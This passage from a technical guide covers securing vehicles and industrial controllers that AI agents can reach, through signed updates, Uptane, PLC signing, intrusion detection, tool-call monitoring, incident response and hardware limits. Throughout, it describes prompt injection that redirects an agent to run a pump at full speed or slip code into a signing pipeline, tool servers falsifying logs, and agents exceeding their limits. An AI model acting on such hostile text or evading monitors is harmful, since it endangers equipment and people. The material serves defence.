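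### How a device checks an update

Suppose a manufacturer releases new firmware for a brake ECU. A secure update takes seven steps:

1. The maker runs the image (the complete firmware file) through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of the image gives a completely different fingerprint.
2. The maker writes a short description containing the hash, the type of ECU and a release number, and signs it with a private key.
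3. The ECU verifies the signature with the maker's public key, which it keeps in memory that ordinary software can't change.
4. It checks that the description matches its own hardware and that the release number is not lower than the installed one.
5. It calculates the hash of the image it received and compares it with the one in the description.
6. If everything matches, it installs the image and keeps the old one as a backup.
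7. At every start-up, a small program in permanent memory checks the firmware again before running it. Engineers call this secure boot.

| Missing protection | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Signature | Anyone who can reach the update function can install their own firmware, as with the insurance dongles of 2015 |
| Protected public key | An attacker swaps in another key and signs malicious firmware with its partner |
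| Hardware check | Genuine firmware for a different model leaves the ECU unable to start |
| Release number | An attacker reinstalls an old genuine version that has a known flaw |
| Hash comparison | A genuine description arrives with an altered image, and the ECU accepts both |
| Backup copy | A power failure during installation leaves the ECU without working firmware |
| Check at start-up | Firmware that someone wrote to the memory by another route runs unnoticed |

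Rollback protection, which makes an ECU refuse older firmware, makes some repairs harder. If new firmware turns out to be faulty, a workshop can't reinstall the previous version, because its version number is lower. The maker has to release the old code again under a higher number.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a file is the latest version. An attacker who controls the connection can keep sending last year's signed description of the available firmware, and the ECU will find nothing new to install. An expiry date in the description limits this "freeze attack", but the ECU then needs a reliable clock.

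### Uptane: two repositories and several keys

A carmaker can't easily rely on one signing key. A car contains electronic control units (ECUs) from many suppliers, and the right combination of firmware versions depends on which ECUs the car has. A server has to write and sign update instructions for each car on request, so its signing key must be online, where an attacker can steal it more easily than a key kept offline. UN Regulation 156 covers how carmakers manage updates, and Uptane is an open technical standard for delivering them securely.

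Uptane uses two repositories. The Image repository holds the firmware images and their signed descriptions, and its most important keys stay offline. The Director repository records which ECUs each car has and uses online keys to sign instructions for that car. A primary ECU in the car downloads from both repositories, checks that their descriptions of each image match, and passes the images to the other ECUs, called secondaries.

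Each repository has four signing roles. Targets signs the descriptions of images, Snapshot lists which descriptions belong together, and Timestamp signs a notice of whether anything is new. Root signs the list of every role's keys and is the only role that can replace a stolen key. On the Image repository, Targets can also let a supplier sign images for its own ECUs.

| Stolen key | What the thief gains | What still stands in the way |
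|---|---|---|
| The Director's online keys | Can tell cars to install genuine images that don't work together | ECUs that check both repositories reject images the Image repository hasn't approved |
| One supplier's key | Can sign malicious images for that supplier's ECUs | The thief must also publish them on the Image repository and get the Director to select them |
| The Image repository's Targets keys | Can sign malicious images for any ECU | The Director must select them |
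| One repository's Root keys | Can replace that repository's other keys | The other repository's descriptions must still match |
| An ECU's own key | Can send false reports of what that ECU has installed | The key can't sign firmware |

An attacker who takes over only Uptane's Director can order a car to install malicious brake firmware, but the primary ECU will find no matching description in the Image repository. If the attacker instead controls only the Image repository, the malicious firmware they publish won't match the hash of the genuine version in the Director's instructions. Uptane's deployment guide still treats a break-in at the Image repository as much more serious than one at the Director, presumably because a Director that automatically copies new descriptions from the repository could approve the malicious image too.

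The guide suggests that Root should need signatures from at least five of eight administrators. If each administrator's key had a 1 per cent chance of theft in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing five or more would be about:

56 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99³ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 180 million

The 56 is the number of ways to choose five keys from eight. The real risk is higher, because an attacker who can steal one key may be able to steal the others in the same way. For the Director's online keys, more keys add no protection, since whoever controls the server can use them all.

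### Where Uptane is weaker

Some secondary ECUs are too slow to check both repositories, so Uptane lets them perform "partial verification", checking only the Director's Targets description. An attacker who steals the Director's Targets key and can send messages on the right bus in the car could then make such an ECU install malicious firmware. A hijacked diagnostic adapter might provide that bus access. These ECUs also can't securely replace a stolen key over the air, so Uptane recommends bringing the cars to a dealer, which would be slow and expensive for a large fleet.

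Carmakers can also weaken the protection through their settings. An ECU accepts an image whose release counter equals the installed one. If a carmaker never raises the counter, it can move freely between versions, but so can an attacker who controls the Director. Raising the counter only for releases that fix a security flaw might be a reasonable compromise. The guide advises against using GPS as the secure clock because forged GPS signals are common. A forged signal that set the clock far ahead would make every current description look expired and stop all updates.

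*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by Kirk and colleagues on a working Uptane system. Uptane's defences held against the attacks they modelled, but freeze attacks and some forgeries became possible when the implementation left out checks such as expiry dates. Using an automated proof tool, Hagen's group also found that the design of UniSUF, another update framework, met its requirements for authentic and up-to-date software. The proof covers only the design, so an implementation that leaves out a check could still be vulnerable.

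*A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues) examines the design of Uptane 2.1 for flaws, concentrating on secondaries that perform only partial verification, the minimum. The analysis checked eight security properties under nine threat scenarios and finished for 69 of the 72 combinations. It found all five known flaws and six new ones, which could let attackers block updates or make cars install the wrong ones. The standards body acknowledged the findings and suggested changes to the specification.

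The study proved only 14 of the combinations free of attacks. This result is less alarming because the attacker already held stolen keys in five of the nine scenarios and had compromised the supply chain in another.

Uptane doesn't cover firmware loaded through OBD or UDS, which is a more basic gap when an AI agent has a diagnostic adapter. An ECU could thoroughly check every update from the carmaker's servers and still accept an unsigned image from a tool that has passed the older seed-and-key test. To close this gap, the ECU has to check every image the same way, whichever route it takes.

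### Why a PLC's control program is harder to sign

A PLC maker can sign firmware because every controller of the same model can run the same file. The control program differs from plant to plant, and the plant's engineers may change it several times a month. The maker can't approve those changes, so the plant would need its own signing key and a controller that checks signatures made with that key.

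*On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems* (2017) found that Rockwell signed the firmware certificates for one of its controllers, but the controller did not check whether new control programs came from an authorised source. According to *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021), most PLCs either lacked a good way to verify a program's author or had one that their owners didn't use.

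Many controllers instead trust the workstation that sends the program. *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2022) found the same flawed login process in controllers from five leading vendors, including a Triconex safety controller. The researchers blamed a design that wrongly assumed the workstation was trustworthy. A Mitsubishi controller had a different flaw. Once somebody had entered the correct password, it no longer checked where privileged requests came from.

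Makers may have fixed these flaws since, but controllers of that age are still within their normal service life. *SoK* (2024), a survey of PLC security, also notes that researchers have shown built-in access controls to be ineffective.

If an agent uses engineering software on an approved workstation to load a program, the PLC trusts the download as it would one from an engineer. Keeping the PLC's mode switch in "Run" can block the download on many models, but when an engineer turns the switch for a planned change, it won't block a bad program.

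A plant could add its own signature to controller programs. After testing a program, an engineer signs it on a separate computer, and a device in front of the PLC forwards only programs with a valid signature. The device also has to block every other route for changing the program, and someone has to look after the signing key for as long as the plant runs.

Engineers also have to decide what the signature covers. Operators routinely change a tank's target level, so a signature over every value in the controller would become invalid almost immediately. The pump's maximum speed and the rule that stops it when its outlet valve is closed should rarely change, so it makes sense to sign those along with the program and leave the target level to the checks on individual commands.

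Comparing the running program with a stored copy can reveal unauthorised changes, but not always. The 2021 survey describes an attack in which someone between the PLC and the workstation removes the malicious code from the PLC's replies, so the engineer sees the original program. In another attack, the malicious program makes the engineering software freeze whenever it tries to read the controller. An engineer who suspects tampering should therefore connect a computer known to be clean directly to the PLC, though this won't help if the firmware has also been altered.

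### The Siemens S7-1500 boot flaw of 2023

Signed firmware protects a controller only if the start-up check is sound. In January 2023, the security company Red Balloon Security disclosed a way to bypass that check on Siemens' S7-1500 controllers. Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities in Siemens PLC devices* reported that more than 120 models were affected.

Siemens' security advisory *SSA-482757* (2023) explains that the controllers lacked an immutable root of trust, an unchangeable part of the hardware that checks the first code to run, so an attacker with physical access could replace the boot image and run any code. The controllers had a security chip, but according to Help Net Security, an attacker who obtained its shared secret material could use the chip to decrypt the firmware and re-encrypt an altered version.

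Red Balloon called the flaws critical, while the advisory rates the vulnerability 4.6 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs physical access. An agent that can only send commands over the network couldn't carry out the attack as Siemens describes it. The more likely danger is a contractor or thief who gets time alone with a controller, or a second-hand unit that someone altered before selling it.

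Siemens planned no fix for the affected units because the problem was in the hardware. It recommended restricting physical access, for example with locked cabinets, and began releasing new hardware versions with a different secure boot mechanism. Its advisory listed 26 of these versions in June 2024 and 38 in January 2025. The 38 included many safety models, and Siemens said it was working on more.

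Owners can't identify the newer hardware by model name. The CPU 1511-1 PN, for example, appears among both the affected and the corrected products, and only the article number distinguishes them. A plant that has installed all available firmware updates may still have controllers with the old boot process.

### Adapters, tool servers and their updates

The agent's own equipment needs the same protection. A diagnostic adapter with malicious firmware can send commands when no agent is running, so it should accept only signed updates, refuse old versions and check its firmware at start-up. But many owners like being able to change a device's software. The hackathon team was able to put a tool server inside a cheap dongle only because the dongle ran firmware that its maker hadn't supplied. An adapter could allow such changes safely by letting the owner install a personal signing key while holding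 down a button on the device.

For a tool server, the owner can record the hash of a reviewed version and refuse to run any other, a practice called pinning. A signature shows only who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, so a malicious developer, or an attacker who steals the developer's key, can release a new version with a valid signature. Pinning blocks that version because its hash differs from that of the version the owner reviewed.

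Pinning should cover the libraries that the server loads as well as its own code, because a malicious library has the same access to the pump. Pinning delays security fixes, since somebody has to review each update before changing the stored hash. This might take an hour for a server with three tools, but would be much more work for one with hundreds of tools and frequent releases.

*ETDI* (2025) proposes signing the tool definitions that an MCP server sends to the agent's program. The developer signs the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions together. The agent's program verifies the signature before it accepts the tool, so it rejects a tool whose description an attacker has changed in transit.

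A developer can still sign a description that contains hostile instructions. *ETDI* makes each version of a definition immutable, so any later change requires a new version and a new signature. This could stop a rug pull if the agent's program asks for approval again when the version changes, but not if it automatically accepts every new version from a known developer.

*MCPSecBench* (2025), a set of security tests for MCP, states formally that after a rug pull, the original tool's verification no longer applies to what runs. The same problem arises if the tool's code changes but its definition doesn't. The owner can prevent this by pinning the code on a server they run, but normally can't tell which code handles a call if the developer hosts the server. Running the server locally is therefore safer for tools that can write to a control network.

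### Harmful changes that pass the signature check

Signing firmware does not prevent harm from a wrong command that the firmware is designed to carry out. Unless something else blocks the command, correctly signed firmware will run a pump at 1,450 rpm with its outlet valve closed, or clear a car's fault codes before anyone has saved them. Signature checks also work only if no write can bypass them. The agent that permanently disabled a PLC in a 2026 security exercise did so by writing to the wrong memory.

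A signed file can still be harmful. Uptane's scope explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package and break-ins at the systems that build it. Signing doesn't catch ordinary errors either. If a plant signed every first draft from the simulator tests of PLC programming, the drafts that failed or broke a safety rule would also have valid signatures.

Many software teams have a signing pipeline that automatically builds and signs each accepted change. If an agent can edit the project and accept its own changes, a hostile instruction in a document it reads could lead it to add malicious code, which the pipeline would then sign without the agent needing the private key. The PLC would accept the resulting program because its signature is valid.

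To prevent this, a person should give the final signature on a computer that the agent can't reach. That person needs to see what has changed since the last approved program, in a form an engineer can read, and the results of tests that the agent didn't write. A second, independent computer can build the program from the same source and compare hashes. This would reveal code inserted by the build server, but not a bad instruction in the source, because both builds would include it.

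The plant could require two engineers to sign any change to a safety rule. This would be inconvenient if a pump failed at night with only one engineer on duty. The plant can therefore keep a signed copy of the last working program, which that engineer can restore without approving new code alone.

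## Monitoring the network, the process and the agent

A write can pass every check on the command, the sender and the file and still be wrong, so the owner also needs a way to notice it soon afterwards. A monitor raises an alarm but doesn't block commands. It can watch the messages on the network, the readings from the physical process or the agent's tool calls. Attacks that don't show up in one of these often show up clearly in another.

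### Message timing on a CAN bus

The simplest detectors for cars only count messages. Most signals on a CAN bus repeat at a fixed interval, so the detector stores the normal interval for each message label and compares it with current traffic. Suppose an ECU sends the road speed every 10 ms and an attacker's device adds one forged message in each gap. The detector then counts about 20 messages with that label in a tenth of a second instead of 10. Normal variation might add or remove one, so the detector can spot the doubling almost immediately.

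*CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) divides attacks on the bus into fabrication, suspension and masquerade. Fabrication adds forged messages, and suspension silences an ECU. Timing exposes both, because too many or too few messages arrive. In a masquerade, the attacker silences the genuine ECU and imitates it at its usual rate. The label still arrives every 10 ms, so a detector that only measures timing cannot detect the attack.

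Timing is also little help with diagnostic requests that an AI agent sends through a dongle, because they have no normal interval. A separate rule could raise an alarm for any diagnostic request that changes something while the car is moving, since a driver's assistant rarely needs to do more than read data then.

### Transmitter fingerprints and learned models

CAN messages don't identify their sender, but ECUs differ slightly in the voltages they put on the wires and in the speed of their clocks. If a clock runs slow by 100 parts per million, a message meant to go out every 10 ms goes out another microsecond late each time, which adds up to 6 ms in a minute. A detector with a record of these patterns can expose many masquerade attacks by raising an alarm when, for example, a road-speed message comes from the wrong transmitter. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of CAN security, lists several voltage-based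 detectors, including VoltageIDS from 2018.

Fingerprints shift with temperature and battery voltage, and replacing an ECU changes the fingerprint completely. A fingerprint also identifies only the transmitter. If an attacker takes over the ECU that normally sends the road speed, the false speed has the right fingerprint. A harmful request from the owner's own dongle also has the right fingerprint.

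Other detectors learn normal driving patterns and flag deviations. Koltai's group compared five detectors, four of which depend on learned patterns beyond message order.

| Detector | What it learns from normal traffic |
|---|---|
| FlowN-Gram | Which message labels usually follow one another |
| MBA-OCSVM | The usual range of message rates and other statistics |
| AssocRules | Which states of the vehicle usually occur together |
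| CANShield-CNN-AE | How groups of signals change together over time |
| CANet-LSTM-AE | How each message's signals develop, and how they relate to the others |

The last two are autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal signals. If a forged speed of zero arrives while the engine speed and gear stay the same, the network reproduces the signals badly, and a large enough error raises the alarm. This can work against a masquerade because it depends on the signals' values, not their timing. But the detector first has to decode those values, and manufacturers usually keep the definitions needed to do this confidential, so researchers often have to work them out from the traffic.

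Published detection rates are hard to apply to another car. Koltai and colleagues ran the five detectors on seven public datasets and found that performance could vary significantly between datasets. A model may learn a quirk of one vehicle or one recording instead of the signs of an attack. The researchers also dropped a widely cited detector from the comparison because its published results appeared to swap the number of attacks it correctly flagged with the number of normal messages it correctly let through. This had inflated its scores, and its developers confirmed the error. An older review that the study cites found that 86 per cent of 42 detection methods concentrated on fabrication and only 7 per cent on masquerade, so high scores often reflect performance on fabrication, which is easier to detect.

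The recordings are also short. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) uses the ROAD dataset, which holds a little over 3.5 hours of traffic from a real vehicle on a dynamometer (a set of rollers), with 12 normal recordings and 33 attacks. Even if all 3.5 hours were normal driving and a detector raised no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.86 an hour (3/3.5, at 95 per cent confidence). The study also considers an attacker who knows how the detector works and crafts messages to cause false alarms, which could lead staff to ignore the detector.

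### Why a small error rate means hundreds of alarms

Suppose a car's network carries 2,000 messages a second and a detector wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the normal ones:

2,000 × 3,600 = 7,200,000 messages an hour

7,200,000 × 0.0001 = 720 false alarms an hour

On a network carrying 2,000 messages a second, a detector that classifies 99.99 per cent of normal messages correctly raises a false alarm every five seconds on average. Because attacks are rare, its alarms are almost useless. If one driving hour in 10,000 contains an attack with 1,000 forged messages, and the detector flags 990 of them, only about one alarm in 7,300 is real. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the detector would have to misclassify no more than about 0.000014 per cent of normal messages.

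A detector raises far fewer false alarms if it waits for several suspicious messages before alerting. At the rate above, it averages 0.2 false flags a second. If these occur independently, five or more fall in the same second only about once in 120 hours, while an attack that forges a hundred messages a second is still easy to detect. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive an hour a day would produce about eight false alarms a day, which a small team could investigate. The real figure would be higher, because false flags tend to come in bursts when an event such as emergency braking makes many signals unusual at once. The detector would also miss a single harmful diagnostic request.

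Decoys avoid most of this problem. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for incidents with AI agents. These recommend deploying "canaries" to catch agents that have exceeded their limits, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A plant could add a SCADA setpoint that isn't connected to any equipment. No normal task writes to it, so almost every alarm deserves attention. But a decoy won't reveal that an agent has sent the wrong speed to the pump it was meant to adjust.

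### Write commands in a plant

An industrial monitor usually receives a copy of the traffic from a network switch, so it can't delay or alter a command. It decodes each request into the sender's address, the type of request, the register or tag, and the new value. The owner defines what is normal, perhaps after a few weeks of recording. For example, the owner might allow only the SCADA server to set pump 2's speed, and only to values between 600 and 900 rpm. The monitor raises an alarm if another computer writes to the PLC, if the value is outside that range, or if somebody loads a program outside a maintenance window.

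False alarms are easier to manage when monitoring an agent's writes, because writes are much rarer than CAN messages. If an agent makes 50 writes a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, staff get one false alarm every two days on average. Encryption can hinder monitoring by hiding the values and leaving only addresses and timing visible, but signing alone does not.

An agent's harmful write can satisfy most of these rules. Its tool server is an approved computer that uses valid credentials and writes to the same register every day. If hostile text makes the agent run pump 2 at full speed, the network message can be identical to one an operator requested. A range rule helps only if full speed is never normal. Otherwise, the difference is whether an operator asked for the write, and the message doesn't show that.

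### Rules about the physical process

A process rule checks whether related readings are consistent with each other. In the 200-cubic-metre tank from the earlier examples, if 120 cubic metres an hour flow in and 40 flow out, the level should rise by about two percentage points every three minutes. If the flow meters show those rates but the level reading stays at 90 per cent, either a reading is wrong or water is escaping.

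The rule needs some tolerance. If each level reading can be off by half a percentage point, a comparison of two readings can be off by a full point, so an engineer might set the alarm at a gap of 1.5 points. A frozen level reading would trigger the alarm after a little over two minutes, almost 13 minutes before the tank overflowed.

Small errors in the flow meters accumulate, however. If both meters are off by 2 per cent and their errors add up, the calculated level drifts by about 1.6 points in an hour, enough to set off a false alarm. The engineer can avoid this by restarting the calculation every ten minutes, but a patient attacker could then hide a rise of 1.4 points in each period without triggering the rule. A tank at 90 per cent would overflow in about 70 minutes. A longer period with a wider tolerance would limit the attacker more but take longer to expose a sudden fault.

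This kind of rule detects false readings, leaks and broken sensors, whatever their cause. It doesn't detect a harmful command that has its normal physical effect. If hostile text makes the agent start the pump, the rise in the tank level still matches the flow meter readings. The owner needs another rule for that case, such as an alarm when the pump runs at full speed while the tank is more than 80 per cent full. A rule that requires flow whenever a pump is running would also detect the pump with the closed outlet valve. If it allowed 20 seconds for a normal start, the trapped water would have warmed by only about 1.2 °C when the alarm sounded.

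The monitor, like the gate's state check, should read the sensors or the PLC directly, because a compromised tool server could give the monitor and the agent the same false values.

Researchers often test process monitors on data from Secure Water Treatment, a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its best-known recording covers seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 36 attacks. Detectors published in the late 2010s typically flagged between two thirds and four fifths of the readings taken during attacks. Some attacks moved a value so slowly or so little that they resembled normal operation. Seven days of normal data can't establish a low false-alarm rate, because a detector that raised no false alarms in that week could still average up to three a week. A 20-year-old plant with drifting sensors would probably produce more false alarms.

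### Logs of tool calls

The agent's records supply context that the network message lacks. A useful entry includes the task, the person who approved it, the tool and its inputs, the reading the agent relied on, the server's reply and the time. The records should also include rejected calls. If the server refuses an agent's request for full speed four times, the requests have done no damage, but someone should investigate why the agent repeated them.

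An attacker who controls the tool server can falsify any log stored there. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends relying on the log of the system that received the command and treating the agent's own account as a claim. In a plant, that log is the SCADA system's or the PLC's record, with a copy kept somewhere the agent can't write. His company sells security services, but the advice costs little to follow. The October practices also recommend treating an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor. If a second language model reviews the logs, a hostile instruction in an alarm text can reach that model too.

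Monitoring needs to cover sequences of calls as well as individual calls. *Uncovering MCP and LLMs*, a talk abstract from the automotive security company Upstream, points out that each call to a connected vehicle may look legitimate even when the sequence is malicious. For example, switching off an alarm and unlocking a door are both ordinary requests, but their order and the time of day can make them suspicious.

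In *AegisMCP*, Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025) built a detector for such sequences in smart homes. A proxy between the agent and its tool servers records when the agent calls a tool or adds a new server, and a network monitor records the outside addresses contacted. Every ten seconds, the detector turns these events into a graph linking agents, tools, servers and addresses. It then scores how unusual each link is, how long and branched the session has become, and whether a newly added server has just come into use.

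For the test, the researchers generated 24 to 48 hours of household activity, in which 10 per cent of sessions were attacks. They used separate data to set each detector's threshold so that the detector would flag at most 2 per cent of normal sessions.

| Detector | Attack sessions caught | False alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AegisMCP | 55.7% | 0.072 |
| Graph model with a separate treatment for each kind of link | 32.9% | 0 |
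| Model of the order of tool calls | 22.8% | 0.036 |
| Network traffic only | 12.7% | 0 |

The comparison supports watching the agent as well as the network, since the traffic-only detector missed seven in eight attacks. AegisMCP still missed 44 per cent. It raised a false alarm only about once in 14 hours, so it presumably stayed well below the 2 per cent cap on the test data. With 27,000 normal sessions in two days, the cap would allow 540 false alarms, or 11 an hour. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, a home or plant where the detector reached the cap would get about 360 false alarms for each real one.

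The detector also faced easier conditions in these tests than it would in a plant. The labels came mainly from simple rules, such as the use of a tool on a newly added server, and the detector looks for some of the same signs. The scored attacks covered data theft and malicious servers, while physical attacks, such as unlocking a door at night, were tested only in separate trials. Nineteen of the 20 devices were emulated, and the other was a real camera with a siren. Zhan and colleagues exclude actions that bypass MCP and assume that the attacker can't tamper with the proxy.

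AegisMCP's most important limit for the pump is that it doesn't inspect the content of calls. Setting pump 2 to 20 per cent would produce much the same events as setting it to 100 per cent. This is good for privacy in a home, but a plant's monitor has to read the value. The ten-second batches are fast enough for a tank that takes 15 minutes to overflow, but not for a robotic arm or a car's brakes.

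### Matching the task to the messages

Comparing the records gives the strongest evidence. In each case below, the tank is actually 90 per cent full and the PLC receives a command to run pump 2 at full speed.

| What happened | Approved task | Agent's call | Level the agent received | What doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text redirected the agent | Summarise a report | 100% | 90% | The task and the call |
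| The tool server changed the speed | Fill the tank | 20% | 90% | The call and the network message |
| A tool falsified the level | Fill the tank | 100% | 30% | The agent's reading and the sensor |
| An attacker wrote to the PLC directly | None | None | None | The network message has no call behind it |

The network message is the same in all four rows, so a monitor that receives only that message cannot tell the four cases apart. If it also receives the other records, it can distinguish them and direct staff to the part that needs attention.

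To match the records, the monitor needs an accurate register map for the drive and synchronized clocks. The owner might allow two seconds between a call and its write, and raise an alarm for any write by the tool server that has no matching call. Legitimate retries complicate the matching because one call can produce three network messages. A call number sent with the command would solve this problem, but a plain Modbus request has no field for one, so the device in front of the PLC would have to record it.

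Matching doesn't catch a bad request that the agent carries out faithfully. If an operator approves running a pump at full speed into a tank that is nearly full, all the records match, and only a process rule or a physical limit can help. The task record also has to come from a program separate from the agent, because otherwise hostile text can change the recorded task as well as the agent's call.

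### Withdrawing write access without stopping the process

After a serious alarm, the plant should take away the agent's ability to write and keep the process running. The quickest way is to have the device in front of the PLC block all writes from the tool server while still passing reads. Operators keep their own route to the equipment. The plant should then revoke the agent's credentials, but this may not be enough on its own, since some systems let an open session continue after a credential becomes invalid.

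Blocking one computer may not be enough either, because an agent can act through several tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised this concern. The owner therefore needs a list of every credential and route the agent has. For a fleet, that includes the account at the telematics company.

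Withdrawing the agent's access doesn't undo its last command. The PLC keeps running with the setpoints it has, so a pump that the agent set to full speed stays there, and the tank it is filling could overflow in 15 minutes if it is already at 90 per cent. An operator has to take over the pump immediately or have the PLC switch to a value that engineers chose in advance. The operator should then check everything the agent has written since the plant was last known to be working properly, and cancel any writes that the tool server has scheduled. Firmware updates are an exception because cutting off a transfer halfway can leave a device unable to start. It may be safer to let a correctly signed update finish while blocking everything else.

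MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from the same workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The October practices recommend automatically shutting down the affected agent and pausing similar ones. Pausing similar agents makes sense in a fleet, where one hostile page can affect many cars. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also want shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. For a plant, a sensible policy is to remove the agent's write access whenever its monitor stops working.

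Automatic withdrawal is reasonable as long as a false alarm causes only inconvenience. If the plant depends on the agent, an attacker who can trigger false alarms could use them to shut it out. Operators must therefore be able to run the process by hand, and they need to practise it. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* describes a CISA programme that asks infrastructure operators to test whether they can isolate systems and still provide essential services. A plant could apply this by withdrawing the agent's access for a few hours during a quiet shift. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that a November 2026 CISA alert about attackers' AI tools also advised organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack. The night operator should be one of them, because 15 minutes may not be long enough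 to reach a manager.

The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though National Law Review notes that they can also apply to those who deploy them. They define a control incident to include an agent's unauthorised use of physical actuators, but only if neither the operator nor an attacker instructed it. This excludes a pump that an agent starts because of hostile text, a gap to which TechRadar's contributor objects. The cause makes little difference to the operator at first, because nobody can tell from a running pump whether an attacker, a mistake or the agent's own initiative started it.

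### Keeping evidence and restarting the agent

Once the equipment is safe, staff should save the evidence before they repair anything. Because a language model's output varies, investigators can't count on reproducing the incident later. The October practices call for time-stamped logs that can reconstruct the agent's actions, along with its rejected calls and the environment it ran in. A plant should also save the PLC's current program, the sensor history and a copy of the network traffic. Reloading the PLC from a backup would restore production but could erase the only copy of a malicious program. For a car, staff should save the fault codes first.

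The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that any model used for cross-checking come from a different family than the one under investigation. Before the agent runs again, the owner should rebuild its software from verified copies and test the monitors, the logs and the shutdown mechanism. The practices also include replaying the incident to confirm that the improved controls would have caught it. In a plant, the replay should run on a simulator or a spare PLC and use the recorded tool calls, since the model might not repeat the mistake.

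## Limits that hold when the software fails

Command checks, credentials and monitors depend on software, so a bug, a wrong setting or an intruder can disable any of them. Other limits still work when the agent or its tool server misbehaves or its credentials are misused, because they are built into the wiring, a mechanical part or a separate device that the agent can't reach.

### Connections that cannot carry a command

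A one-way link, or data diode, is often an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. A firewall can also block traffic into the plant, but somebody can change its rules. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, notes that a diode cannot be reprogrammed to pass data both ways.

In most industrial protocols, a client sends a request and waits for a reply, so traffic must flow in both directions. A unidirectional gateway therefore has a computer on each side. The inner computer reads the PLCs or the historian and sends copies of the data across the one-way link. The outer computer stores the copies and uses them to answer the agent's requests. If the agent tries to write, the command stops at the outer computer, which should return an error. Otherwise the agent may report a change that never happened.

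With a one-way link, the agent can't request a reading that the plant doesn't export, or get one more often than the export runs. The receiver can't ask for lost data again, so the sender may have to transmit everything twice. The link also rules out remote maintenance, and OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026), a set of lecture notes, warns that a diode can't replace the connections engineers use to log in from outside. A plant that adds a two-way connection for its suppliers has to keep the agent's computer off that connection.

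A cheaper option is to export data to an ordinary server and run the analysis there. CISA and ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) recommend pushing data out of the plant so that an AI system needs no permanent access to the control network. Without a diode, this protection still depends on the firewall's settings.

The closest equivalent in a car is a listen-only CAN interface. Many CAN chips have a mode in which they receive every frame but transmit nothing, not even the acknowledgement bit. The other ECUs still acknowledge each frame, so the car works normally. Software usually turns this mode on, so an attacker who replaces the adapter's firmware can turn it off. A safer design leaves out the connection from the chip to the circuit that drives the bus, so that no firmware can restore it.

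A listen-only adapter can't send diagnostic requests, so an agent using one can't request fault codes or use UDS. It could answer the driver's question about idle speed only if the engine speed is sent over that bus and the developer knows how to decode it. If a gateway keeps ordinary traffic away from the diagnostic port, the adapter may receive nothing.

### The PLC's mode switch

Many PLCs have a key-operated switch on the front. On Rockwell Automation's controllers, the RUN position blocks online edits, program downloads and firmware updates, according to the manual page *Change the Operation Mode*. Rockwell recommends leaving the switch in RUN during operation and removing the key.

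A key switch set to RUN stops class 3 and class 4 writes, which change the program or the firmware, but usually not class 1 writes. Operators need to change setpoints while the plant runs, so a controller in RUN normally still accepts new values, including an agent's. According to Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers reject even new values in RUN unless the control program allows them.

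The switch's middle position has different effects on different controllers. On a Triconex controller, REMOTE allows new values but not program changes. On Rockwell's controllers, remote lets an engineer edit the program over the network, even while the equipment is running. A technician who works with both could leave a Rockwell controller in remote, wrongly assuming that this blocks program changes.

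Efficient Plant's *Security Resides in PLC Run Mode* reports that maintenance staff routinely leave the key switch in the program or remote position, where the controller accepts program changes, because it saves them walking to the controller with the key. Dragos, which sells monitoring software, suggests an alarm on the operators' screen whenever the switch leaves RUN.

The FBI advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) also tells owners to set the controller's switch to the run position. Its July update adds that they should check the program first, because the switch protects a malicious program as well as a good one.

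### Interlocks, relief valves and an ECU's own limits

An interlock prevents an action until a condition is met. For the pump with the closed outlet valve, an electrician could run the motor's power circuit through a switch on the valve. The motor would then get no power while the valve was closed, whatever the PLC commanded. A timer relay could let the motor run with the valve closed for 20 seconds during a normal start.

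Engineers often put interlocks in the PLC's program instead, which is cheaper but gives an attacker a way to remove them. At one US site, the FBI found that attackers had loaded a program that kept some of the original logic but overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. The advisory also reports changes that disabled shutdowns and alarms, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to operators.

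A relief valve works without software or electricity. A spring holds it shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open. It can still fail if it corrodes shut, or if somebody closes another valve in the pipe leading to it, so it needs regular inspection.

An ECU's own limits apply to every sender, but they are weaker because they are software, and new firmware can remove them. In the 2015 Jeep demonstration, the researchers could send messages to the steering but could take it over only in reverse. Such a limit is more reliable if the ECU measures the relevant condition itself. For example, a brake controller with its own wheel-speed sensors doesn't have to rely on a speed message from the bus. The carmaker can also fit a steering motor too weak to overpower the driver.

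### A second controller with one job

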